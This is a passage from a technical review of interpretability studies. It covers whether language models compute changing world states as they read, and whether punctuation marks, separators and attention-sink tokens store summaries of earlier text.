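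An experiment on verbs would also have to avoid words that reveal the new state by themselves. A probe at "opened" could predict that the chest is open from the word alone. "The cellar lock toggled" avoids this, because the new state depends on the old one. A researcher could write pairs of stories that end with this sentence but start with the lock in opposite states, then test whether a probe at "toggled" reads the new state and whether swapping the vectors there changes a later answer. Even where the word order allows a verb to hold the new state, a model trained on ordinary text may not compute it until a question requires it.

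## In ordinary text, is a changed state worked out before it is asked for?

A model reading a box story doesn't need to work out where everything is until the question comes. Tang and colleagues tested whether models trained on ordinary text and code keep a running state anyway, and concluded that they work out the state only after the question is asked.

### Four hypotheses

Their first two hypotheses concern what the model does from token to token:

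- **H1:** The model updates the whole world state as it reads, so a single vector near the end holds the contents of every box, whichever box the question names.
- **H2:** The model keeps no such state, and gathers the facts about one box only when the question names it.

If H2 is right, the model could still apply the operations in order, using successive layers at the last token. The other two hypotheses concern this possibility:

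- **H3:** The model applies the operations on that box one at a time, in successive layers.
- **H4:** The model combines them in parallel, in the same layers.

In the running example, Box 1 first holds the peach, then gains the watch, and finally gains the apple. Under H3, a probe for the earliest contents should do best in a lower layer than a probe for the final contents. Under H4, both probes should do best around the same layers, but the probe for the earliest contents should be less accurate.

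### What probes can read at the end of the story

To test H1, Tang and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, one for each possible object, on the vector at the final "the". Each predicted which box held its object, or "not present". To test H2, they used 100 yes-or-no classifiers that predicted whether each object was in the box in the question. They scored both sets only on the objects that the story mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the H1 classifiers scored below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The H2 classifiers reached about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

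Classifiers that predicted whether the story mentions an object at all also scored high. The vector therefore holds information about objects in the other boxes, but the probes rarely identified which box each one was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The final "the" comes after the question has named a box, so the model might have held the whole state earlier and then dropped most of it. To check this, the researchers also probed the full stop after the last operation, the last position before the question. They report better results from "the" than from this full stop or from any other token in the question.

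A model could also spread a running state over the story, storing each box's new contents at the sentence that changed them. The box number is a good place to look for this, because in these stories it comes after the verb and the object. The table gives the scores, in percent, of probes for a box's contents.

| Position | Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box numbers in the operations | CodeLlama-13B | 88 | 29 | 13 |
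| Box numbers in the operations | Llama-3.1-70B | 85 | 51 | 15 |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found about half of the objects in the affected boxes, but about six in seven of their predictions that an object was present were wrong. Precision was even lower at the box number in the question, even though the model has by then processed which box it needs. In CodeLlama, the contents of that box become readable only in the last few tokens.

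The layer-by-layer results support H4. In both models, probes for earlier contents didn't consistently peak in lower layers than probes for the final contents, even though the researchers used only stories the model had answered correctly.

### Adding an object

If the model doesn't work out the changed state in advance, each operation has to leave information that the model can use at the final "the". An addition does this in almost the same way as a line of the description. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that retrieve "watch" after "Put the watch into Box 1" and compared them with the heads that retrieve "peach", which was there from the start. The two sets of heads partly overlapped at the final "the" but were mostly different at the box numbers. The heads at the box numbers still have a similar function, because the researchers could swap the earliest group between the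 two circuits and still get accurate answers.

Both circuits also use the same directions in the residual stream to pass on an object's place in the list, so the model seems to treat the addition as another entry in the list of what is where. This works less well when a box has two entries. After a single addition, CodeLlama gave the exact contents only about 19% of the time, because it usually named either the added object or the original ones and rarely both.

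### Removing an object

A removal can't work this way, because the model has to avoid outputting a word it would otherwise retrieve. Tang and colleagues compared the raw scores of objects at the final "the" with and without a removal sentence in the story. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. The object also fell behind, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which aren't code models, also show the effect.

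This suggests that the model marks the object as gone without regard to the box. That causes no errors in the original stories, because no object is ever in two boxes.

To find the mark, the researchers trained a probe for each combination of object and box, with three possible labels: the object is in the box, something has removed it, or it was never there. They call the signals for the first two labels the "exist tag" and the "remove tag". In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe can read the remove tag at both "jar" and "2", but only erasing it at "jar" brings the jar back into the model's answer.

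The model still left the jar out after stronger changes at "2", in which the researchers erased the tag in many layers at once, reversed it, or strengthened the existence tag instead. The vector at "2" contains the more precise fact, that the jar has left Box 2, but the model acts on the cruder mark at "jar".

The tags also don't combine into a running state, and each can be read only within its own sentence. Tang and colleagues trained probes at each box number to read the status of every object and box mentioned so far, and the probes' accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

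### Moving an object

A move combines the two operations. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" leaves a removal tag at "apple" and an existence tag at the final "1". The table shows the effect of erasing each tag.

| Sentence | At the object's name | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the watch into Box 1" | The watch disappears, but the model often gets the other objects wrong too | The watch disappears and the peach stays |
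| "Remove the jar from Box 2" | The jar comes back | No change |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", asking about Box 0 | The apple comes back | No change |
| The same sentence, asking about Box 1 | Similar to "Put" | The apple disappears |

When the erasure at "watch" went wrong, the model named an object from a neighbouring position in the list about 80% of the time. Information about order had survived the erasure and still guided retrieval.

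The errors of the probes at "apple" are a little further evidence against a running state at the object's name. On move sentences, these probes seem to do little better than guess whether a box is the one the apple leaves or the one it enters. Llama-3.1-70B's probes peaked at about 84%, which is what they would score by getting every addition and removal right and guessing on moves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to word order, since the sentence hasn't yet named either box. But the earlier text has already placed the apple in Box 0, so the probes could tell the two boxes apart if the vector at "apple" held the apple's current box in a form they could read.

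### Three predicted failures

If removal ignores the box, the model should make mistakes in stories where the box matters. It should also make mistakes when an object returns after its removal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three kinds:

- **Wrong box:** The hat is in Box 3, and the story then says "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two of the same:** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. After "Remove the pill from Box 0", Box 3 should still contain its pill.
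- **Return:** "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." Box 0 should now contain the peach.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how many of these errors the researchers repaired by erasing the removal tag at the object's name, in whichever layer worked best.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B, errors | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
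| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of the same | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The second kind of story is the cleanest test, because in the first even a person might take "Box 0" for a mistake and remove the hat anyway. In the second, the instruction is clear, but the model still often removes the wrong pill. Erasing one tag at one word corrects about three-quarters of these errors in both models, so the tag is probably their main cause.

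The third prediction holds only for the smaller model. Llama-3.1-70B made about three errors in 300 stories, so its 50% repair rate means very little. A mark that only means "gone" can't explain its low error rate, because the model must also take account of which sentence came later. It could do this without a running state, for example by giving more weight to the later sentence when it reaches the question. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these errors, probably because the model also has to put the two operations in the right order.

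### How far can the conclusion be trusted?

The three main models, CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, are base models from 2023 and 2024. They haven't had the training in written reasoning and tool use that current agents get. They also often fail the task. Given only the story and the start of the answer, CodeLlama listed the right contents 5% of the time when one operation had affected the box in the question, or 13% if empty boxes are left out. A model may hold no running state simply because it can't track the boxes.

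Llama-3.1-70B is a better test, but the researchers probed it in the same bare format, where it was right 29% of the time after one operation. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 91% of the time, so they didn't probe the model when it was tracking best. Examples can also change how a model does the task. In CodeLlama without examples, a removal affects the scores of objects in boxes near the box asked about more than the scores of objects in boxes further away. With two examples, this difference largely disappears.

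The failure of the whole-world probes is weaker evidence than the success of the single-box probes. Linear probes also failed on Othello boards until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A language model might likewise hold the state of the boxes in a form that classifiers trained to predict which box an object is in can't read.

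The two sets of probes also had unequal amounts of training data. They were trained on about 5,000 prompts, which draw on 100 possible objects, so any one object appears in only a small share of the prompts. For the whole-world probes, that share was split among seven boxes.

The evidence from removals doesn't depend on these probes. A model answering from an accurate list of each box's contents should not lose a pill from Box 3 when someone takes another from Box 0. CodeLlama makes this mistake, so at least in stories like these, it isn't answering from such a list. Llama-3.1-70B makes the same mistake in about a quarter of cases, so it can't be relying on one consistently either.

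Tang and colleagues also suggest why their models differ from the permutation models trained by Li, Guo and Andreas, which do combine moves as they go. In the box stories, the answer is a word already in the text, and each operation names the object it affects. The model can find "apple" and check what happened to it, so it gains little from storing updated contents at every step. The permutation models also had to output the current order after every move, whereas the box-story models don't have to output a box's contents before the question.

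Tang and colleagues use their results to explain why models track objects better when they reason in writing. The tags at box numbers become harder to read as the story gets longer, and written steps shorten the stretch over which the model must rely on them. This makes sense for additions, where the model uses the tag at the box number, but is less convincing for removals, where the model uses a tag at the object's name that hardly fades. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* also proposes that a written word carries a result from the deep layers back to the first, giving the model a running state that its activations lacked.

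### A swap that names no objects

If models work out a changed state only at the question because each operation names its objects, they might do so earlier when an operation names none, such as a swap. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used stories in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", followed by a question about what Box R contains.

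The model could rewrite the contents of the boxes as soon as it reads the swap. Alternatively, it could keep the original links and redirect the search when the question comes. If we number the boxes 0, 1 and 2 in order of mention, the second method needs only this rule for the two swapped boxes $i$ and $j$:

$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \text{ for any other box}$$

Box R is number 0, and the rule turns 0 into 1, so the model retrieves the sock, which the description linked to number 1. It never needs a vector that places the sock in Box R.

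Patching experiments favoured the second method. The word "sock" influenced the answer directly from its original place in the description rather than through the box names in the swap sentence, although information about the boxes did pass through that sentence.

Oh and Demberg also replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with the one from a story with a different outcome. If this vector held the new contents of all the boxes, replacing it should change the answers about all of them, but it had only a small effect, limited to one box. Replacing the vector at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. That is partly to be expected, since the model produces its answer from that vector, so the weak result at the full stop is more informative.

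A further experiment in Gemma-2-9B showed that one group of heads selects the location of the answer and other heads retrieve the word. The researchers took the first group's attention pattern from a story where the answer was in the first clause and imposed it on the original story. The raw score for "rabbit", the object in the original's first clause, rose by 6.79. As a control, they used the pattern from a story with the same boxes and swap but different objects, whose answer was "egg". This raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26.

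Three of the four models tested (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) solved the task at least 99% of the time, so weak tracking can't explain the result. Llama-3.2-3B solved it 71% of the time. The study also weakens the idea that changed states aren't worked out until they are asked for only because operations name their objects.

But a single swap is an easy case, because the original description and the swap are enough to find the answer. The results held when the researchers added more boxes and a distracting second swap. If several swaps affected the same box, however, the model would have to apply the rule repeatedly, and storing an intermediate result might be worthwhile.

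### Sums at the last token

Mental arithmetic raises the same question in a simpler form. To work out 42 + 20 − 15, a model could compute 62 at the "20" and subtract 15 later, or it could leave everything to the last token. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this in Llama-3-8B by restricting what each token could do:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many sums that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere.
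2. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone.

The researchers had to let every token attend to the opening token throughout, because the model fails without it. The replacement in the first step is

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{15} \mid \text{token } t\right]$$

For the "20", this average can encode that the token is the second number in a sum, but it contains no information about the 42. So no token before the last one can hold the subtotal. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still answered correctly in 99.5% of the cases that the full model got right.

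This shows that the model doesn't need a running subtotal, though the full model might still compute one that it doesn't use. Two other results make it less likely that such a subtotal matters. When Mamidanna and colleagues left the model otherwise intact but stopped the last token from attending to the numbers, just in the first of the two transfer layers, accuracy dropped sharply on every task. For sums of three numbers, they also found one important head for each number, which suggests that the last token collects the numbers separately.

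However, the result doesn't extend to stories. The same restricted model scored 100% on "The sum of A and B is", where A and B are numbers. On "John has A cookies. He gave Jane B cookies. John now has", the full model was right 99.4% of the time, but the restricted model got only 2% of those cases right. The restricted model also failed on short Python programs that set two variables and print their sum or difference.

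*All for One* is weak support for on-demand state in ordinary text, because it fails on the cookie problem, the closest of these tasks to tracking a changing state. That failure isn't evidence for a running state either. The model may work out John's new total before the last token, but it may instead copy the numbers to other words first, or fetch them in layers other than the two the experiment allowed.

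### Is there a map of the whole?

Models can also combine facts that never change either before or after they are asked about them. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then asked about relations that the text leaves unstated, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. For the family stories, they instructed the models to keep track of who is related to whom as they read.

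A model could store the two links separately and combine them when asked. Or it could record each person's position in the whole family, so that the vectors for the words introducing Carol would already place her two generations below Alice. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used a second text, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from this text into the first. If those vectors hold only the link between Beth and Carol, which is the same in both texts, Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. If they hold Carol's position in the family, she should become Alice's sister.

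Carol generally remained the granddaughter, and results were similar across the 14 kinds of relation tested, including ages, company hierarchies and gene networks. The models mainly stored the links separately and combined them when asked the question.

There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two texts in Gemma-3-27B, the model answered some questions as if the transplanted vectors carried Carol's place, and another as if the same vectors carried only the link. In Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors at the second relation word ("daughter") varied with both statements, while those at "Carol" varied mainly with the latest one. So the model seems to combine some facts before any question appears, and the result is easier to see at a relation word than at a name.

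This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that models trained on ordinary text never combine facts until asked, but it is much weaker evidence against the conclusion about boxes. The family stories contain two facts and no changes. The pattern at "daughter" comes from a plot of the activations, which can't show whether the model uses it. The transplant changed some answers, but it covered both the relation word and the name, so it can't show which was responsible. However, Tang and colleagues didn't probe every word of the operations, so they could have missed combined information at a verb or a preposition.

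The transplant by Qin and colleagues also replaced the vectors only up to and including "Carol", so the full stop after her name kept its original vector. If a model stored the combined relation at that full stop, Carol could have remained Alice's granddaughter for that reason alone.

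## Do punctuation marks store a summary of what came before?

A model could plausibly store a summary of a sentence at its full stop. The full stop comes after every word of the sentence, so its vector can include information from all of them, and the mark has little meaning of its own to encode. Several experiments have found useful information at punctuation marks, but almost all of it concerns facts that stay the same throughout the text.

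### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested the open model Pythia-2.8B on short stories about two people. In one, John hates parties and Mark loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". The attention heads that contribute to this answer attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words in that phrase.

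To find out what the heads take from the comma, the researchers patched in activations from a story with the opposite preferences. An ordinary patch could miss the information, because changing the comma's vector also changes how much attention it receives. The model might then attend to "hates" instead and give the same answer. So they froze the attention weights at their original values and replaced only the content that the heads copy. If $v_j$ is that content at position $j$, $v'_j$ is its counterpart in the other story, and $S$ is the set of patched positions, a head's output at position $i$ becomes

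$$\sum_{j \notin S} a_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\, v'_j$$

The table shows how much each patch changed the difference between the raw scores of the two answers.

| What they replaced | Change in score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Only the words before the comma | −38% |
| Only the commas | −37% |

The two commas therefore mattered about as much as all the words before them. In another version, each preference phrase ended with a full stop, followed by irrelevant text such as a description of John's red hat. Tigges and colleagues compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases.

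| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no filler, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect. With 22 tokens of filler, they had 15% more effect than the phrases. The model seems to rely more on the full stop, relative to the phrase, as the distance grows. But the ratio would also rise if the phrase's effect shrank and the full stop's stayed the same, so these numbers don't show that the model stores more at the full stop in longer texts.

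The effect also appears in real film reviews. The researchers chose reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then erased the sentiment direction from the activations. Erasing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and erasing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy but only about a quarter of the lost score difference (18% out of 71%). Replacing the entire comma vectors with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, hardly more than erasing the sentiment direction alone. Sentiment therefore seems to be most of what the model uses at commas for this task.

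Sentiment collects at some words as well as at punctuation. When a review ended with "Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small collected the review's sentiment at that last "movie". In the party stories, some heads copied the preference to the second mention of John's name and to "feels", and later heads read it from those positions.

### Truth at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar pattern for the truth of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in vectors from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. Patching affected the answer at three places: the city's name, the last word of the statement together with its full stop, and the end of the prompt.

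The vectors at this middle place might encode whether the statement is true. To test this, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They added the resulting direction to the vectors for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse). A direction learned from statements about cities also worked on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, scoring 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. A direction from an ordinary linear classifier scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately.

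The full stop might instead encode how predictable the sentence was. The experiments are evidence against this but don't rule it out. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text performed worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but after "Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. However, adding the direction for likely text moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain.

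True and false statements also separated clearly at the full stop when the prompt contained no labelled examples and no question. The model therefore computes something closely related to truth without being asked. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the patching pattern at the end of the statement appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words, so the full stop may hold this information for some topics but not others.

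### Rebuilding the text from one vector

Sentiment and truth are each a single property. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked how much of the preceding text a single position holds:

1. They ran a text through the model and saved one token's vectors from every layer.
2. A small trained network combined these vectors into one.
3. A trainable copy of the language model received the combined vector as input and tried to write out everything that came before the token.

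The score is the copy's error on the real text,

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the earlier tokens. A lower score means that the vector gives away more of the text. On passages from Wikipedia, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Nouns had the highest.

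Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor words to collect the meaning of the text. Another possible explanation is that the model needs a lot of context to predict what follows them, since almost any noun can follow "the" and almost any sentence can follow a full stop. After a noun, the next token is often "of" or a comma, and the vector also has to identify the noun. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also pools all the layers, so it doesn't show whether any one layer holds the text.

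A reconstruction can get a low score and still lose the details. In a box story, "Box 2" and "Box 3" differ by a single token, so a reconstruction that got every box number wrong could still get a low score if the rest was right. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the state could be derived from the vector.

The researchers also removed all punctuation from the text of two benchmarks. This lowered the scores of four small models by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which hides short facts in long passages. Removing the articles "a", "an" and "the" had no consistent effect on BABILong. For example, Llama-3-8B scored 38.8% with them and 38.9% without. Removing punctuation also makes the text harder to parse, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the models store anything at punctuation marks.

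### Rule questions in three models

Chauhan and colleagues used RuleTaker, a set of short texts, each with facts, rules and a question, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is true, false or unknown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B on this task, which raised the models' accuracy from 27–45% to 93–96%.

They then ran their zeroing tests one layer at a time. The full stops and the question mark together were both necessary (accuracy collapsed without them) and sufficient (they were enough on their own) in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

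The result for GPT-2 looks less striking when the two marks are separated:

| Mark tested alone in GPT-2 | Layers where necessary | Layers where sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 4 and 7–11 | 4 and 7–11 |
| Full stops | 0–4 | 7 |

The question mark is the last token in the prompt, so it is also the query position, and its importance in the late layers is weak evidence about the role of punctuation itself.

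The finding that full stops are necessary in layers 0 to 4 does concern punctuation inside the text, but zeroing them can't show why they are necessary. Zeroing a full stop might destroy a stored fact, or it might disturb other tokens that attend heavily to the mark whatever it contains. The researchers didn't run the same test on ordinary words, so it isn't clear whether zeroing an equal number of those would do as much damage.

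Their swapping experiment is more informative. They took a text that begins "Dave is nice" and replaced the vector at its first full stop with the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another text. Then they asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" Nothing else in the first text says that Ben is purple, so an answer of "true" suggests that the full stop carried the fact. DeepSeek gave the answer that matched the other text about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, but only about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also did so most often at layer 4, while swaps in Gemma had almost no effect.

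In DeepSeek and GPT-2, swapping the words of the sentence stopped working well at about the same layer. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the fact moves from the words to the full stop in the early layers. In GPT-2, it may then move to the question mark around layer 7.

The researchers offer two explanations for the differences between models. A model with a short context window may depend more on compressing text early, or Gemma may differ because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. The first explanation doesn't fit the context lengths they report, about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek relied on punctuation more than Gemma did. The second is possible, but the models also differ in size, design and fine-tuning method (the researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but only a small set of added weights in the other two). Three models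 are too few to separate these causes, and the researchers call their interpretations speculative in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper.

### Keeping only the separators

If a model stores what it needs at punctuation marks, it should be able to work without most of the other tokens. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this as a way to save memory. A model generating text normally keeps data from every earlier token so that later tokens can attend to it. They kept this data only for the first three tokens, the most recent tokens and nine kinds of separator, including commas, full stops, tabs and line breaks.

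The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nobody had trained this model to work with missing tokens.

| Tokens kept, besides the first three | Share of memory | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78% |
| Separators and the last 256 tokens | 47% | 77% |
| Two kinds of separator and the last 256 tokens | 36% | 71% |
| Every fourth token and the last 256 tokens | 49% | 73% |
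| The last 380 tokens | 48% | 71% |

Keeping separators worked better than keeping tokens at regular intervals, even though the latter used slightly more memory. This is good evidence that an ordinary instruction-tuned model already stores useful information at separators, but it isn't clear how specific that information is. Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the problem, and the last 256 tokens probably covered much of the problem and the model's own working. The model may therefore have needed little from the discarded text beyond the general form of an answer.

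Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it, and the model usually succeeded. They argue that the separators must have held the sentence, because the model no longer had the sentence's other tokens. But in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct version of this test, the first two and last two layers could still attend to every token, so the model could have retrieved the sentence directly from those tokens.

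Training strengthens this ability and can force a model to acquire it. The researchers trained a version of Pythia-160M from scratch in which each token could attend only to the first tokens, the separators and the 64 most recent tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it was right 29% of the time. A version without access to distant separators scored 27%, and an unrestricted one scored 33%. In the first model, information from distant text can reach the current token only through a few routes, so training strongly favors storing information at separators. The result is therefore weak evidence about where an unrestricted model stores the same information.

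Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed only 200 steps of fine-tuning to match its unrestricted score on GSM8K. The base version needed 500.

Later compression methods use punctuation in several ways, not all of which require the marks to store anything. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) adds new tokens after each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark and trains the model to compress the text into them, so the mark determines only where the storage goes. *SABlock* (2025) uses commas and full stops to cut a text into segments before deciding which tokens to discard. *DynSplit-KV* (2026) instead chooses its boundaries by measuring how later tokens attend to each delimiter, because fixed punctuation rules adapt poorly to different texts.

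Separators can also help a model without additional training. *SepSeq* (2026) inserts them into long lists of numbers and reports better accuracy and answers that are 16% shorter on average. The paper attributes this to more focused attention, since models otherwise tend to lose track of their position in the list and repeat themselves. A separator could focus attention by marking a boundary, even if its vector held no summary of the numbers before it.

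A line break is the clearest case of a mark that holds a computed quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. Some features that are active just after a line ends encode how many characters were still free on that line. This helps the model predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. The model has to compute this quantity from all the words in the line. But the quantity describes the layout of the text, and the model needs it immediately.

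### What a test of world state would need

Apart from the line-break study, these experiments use facts that don't change, so they don't test whether a punctuation mark holds something the model has to update. John hates parties throughout, Toronto stays in Canada, and no later sentence changes Ben's colour. A full stop that holds "Ben is purple" may hold only the content of its own sentence. If every full stop did this, the model would have a list of events but would still have to combine them to get the current state. The box-story experiments that examined the full stop after the last operation found little sign of a combined state there.

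A direct test needs two stories with the same starting state and the same last sentence but different outcomes. Suppose the cellar and the attic both start locked:

- **Base story:** "Ann toggled the attic lock. Bob toggled the cellar lock." Both rooms end up unlocked.
- **Source story:** "Ann toggled the cellar lock. Bob toggled the cellar lock." Both rooms end up locked.

The researcher copies the vector at the last full stop from the source story into the base story, then asks about each room.

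| What the model uses from the last full stop | Cellar | Attic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only what Bob did | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| The new state of the cellar | Locked | Unlocked |
| The new state of both rooms | Locked | Locked |

The full stop might also carry a record of what Ann did, and that record could change the answers even if the model had not combined the two events. A linear probe can help rule this out. If the number of toggles varies from story to story, a lock's state depends on whether that number is odd or even, which a linear probe can't compute from separate records of each toggle. A probe that reads the state at the full stop would therefore show that the model had combined the toggles, and the swap would show whether the model uses the result.

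Making the same swap at the word "lock", just before the full stop, would show whether the full stop stores anything that the word doesn't. Versions with a line break or no mark in place of the full stop would test whether punctuation matters or only the end of the sentence. Some stories should have filler before the question, since reliance on full stops seemed to grow with distance in the sentiment experiments. The experiment should also use a model that can track the locks without fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might create the storage that the experiment is meant to detect.

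Varying what follows the punctuation mark would also help. The word after a sentence about a lock rarely depends on whether the door is open, but it does in a log that prints the lock's status after every command. If the state appears at the end of the line only in such logs, the model is probably computing it for the next prediction, and we shouldn't expect a monitor to find it at every full stop.

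## Do the opening token and the markers between turns hold state?

Many language models put a special opening token at the start of every input, and chat models add markers that show where each message begins and ends. Later tokens often attend strongly to these special tokens, but that is poor evidence that the model stores a summary of the conversation there. The opening token often receives more attention than any other token, even though it comes before the story and so can't hold any facts about it.

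### Why the first token attracts attention

An attention head turns its raw scores $s_{ij}$ into weights with a formula called softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Attention weights are all above zero and add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head normally attends to the names of boxes, but none of the 100 tokens available to it is a box name. If all the scores are equal, the head copies 1% of each token and adds a mix of irrelevant information. The head does less harm if it attends almost entirely to one token that gives it very little to copy. If that token has a score of 10 and the other 99 have a score of 0, it gets 99.6% of the attention.

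Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads in Llama and other widely used models. The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first one, which makes it a convenient sink. The survey also describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Adding 1 to the denominator of the formula allows the weights to add up to less than one, which cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

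Sinks usually come with massive activations, a few numbers in a token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, unusually large weights in an early feed-forward layer produce them. They stay in the residual stream through most of the network, where attention layers turn them into high scores, and they shrink in the last layers. They appear in the same few places in the vector and vary little between inputs.

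### Why the opening token can't hold state

The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so texts that begin with the same tokens have identical vectors at those tokens. The opening token therefore can't encode anything about the story. Neither can other fixed text at the start of every conversation, such as the developer's instructions or the header of the user's first message.

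The model relies on the opening token as a constant, so copying its vector from one box story into another has no effect, but removing the token can do severe damage. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model generating a long text failed once the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them. Someone who only removed tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that the opening token is the most important place for tracking boxes.

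How much attention the opening token receives can still depend on the story. For example, a head may attend more to the opening token when it finds no match for "Box 1". But that difference changes the vector at the attending token, so a probe would have to be applied there to detect it.

*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence about where models use computation. It added trainable gates to Llama and Gemma models to control how much of each layer's output enters the residual stream. The early layers used more computation on the opening token and punctuation, while deeper layers used more on words with more content. The extra computation at punctuation might concern the preceding text, but this can't explain the extra computation at the opening token, which has no text before it.

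### Sinks later in the text

Sinks also form further into a text, often at full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning. Their vectors can depend on everything that came before, so the argument about the opening token doesn't apply to them. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that models use these later sinks to mark groups of tokens, in three steps:

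1. **Catch:** The tokens after a sink attend strongly to it.
2. **Tag:** The attention layer copies a large activation from the sink to all of these tokens, which gives them a shared mark.
3. **Release:** The tokens keep the mark in the residual stream, where deeper layers can use it to treat them as a group.

They demonstrate the idea with a small two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, the answer should be 3. Each vector has two parts, one for the number and one for the tag. The table uses a tag strength of 100.

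| Token | Starting vector | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) |
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) |

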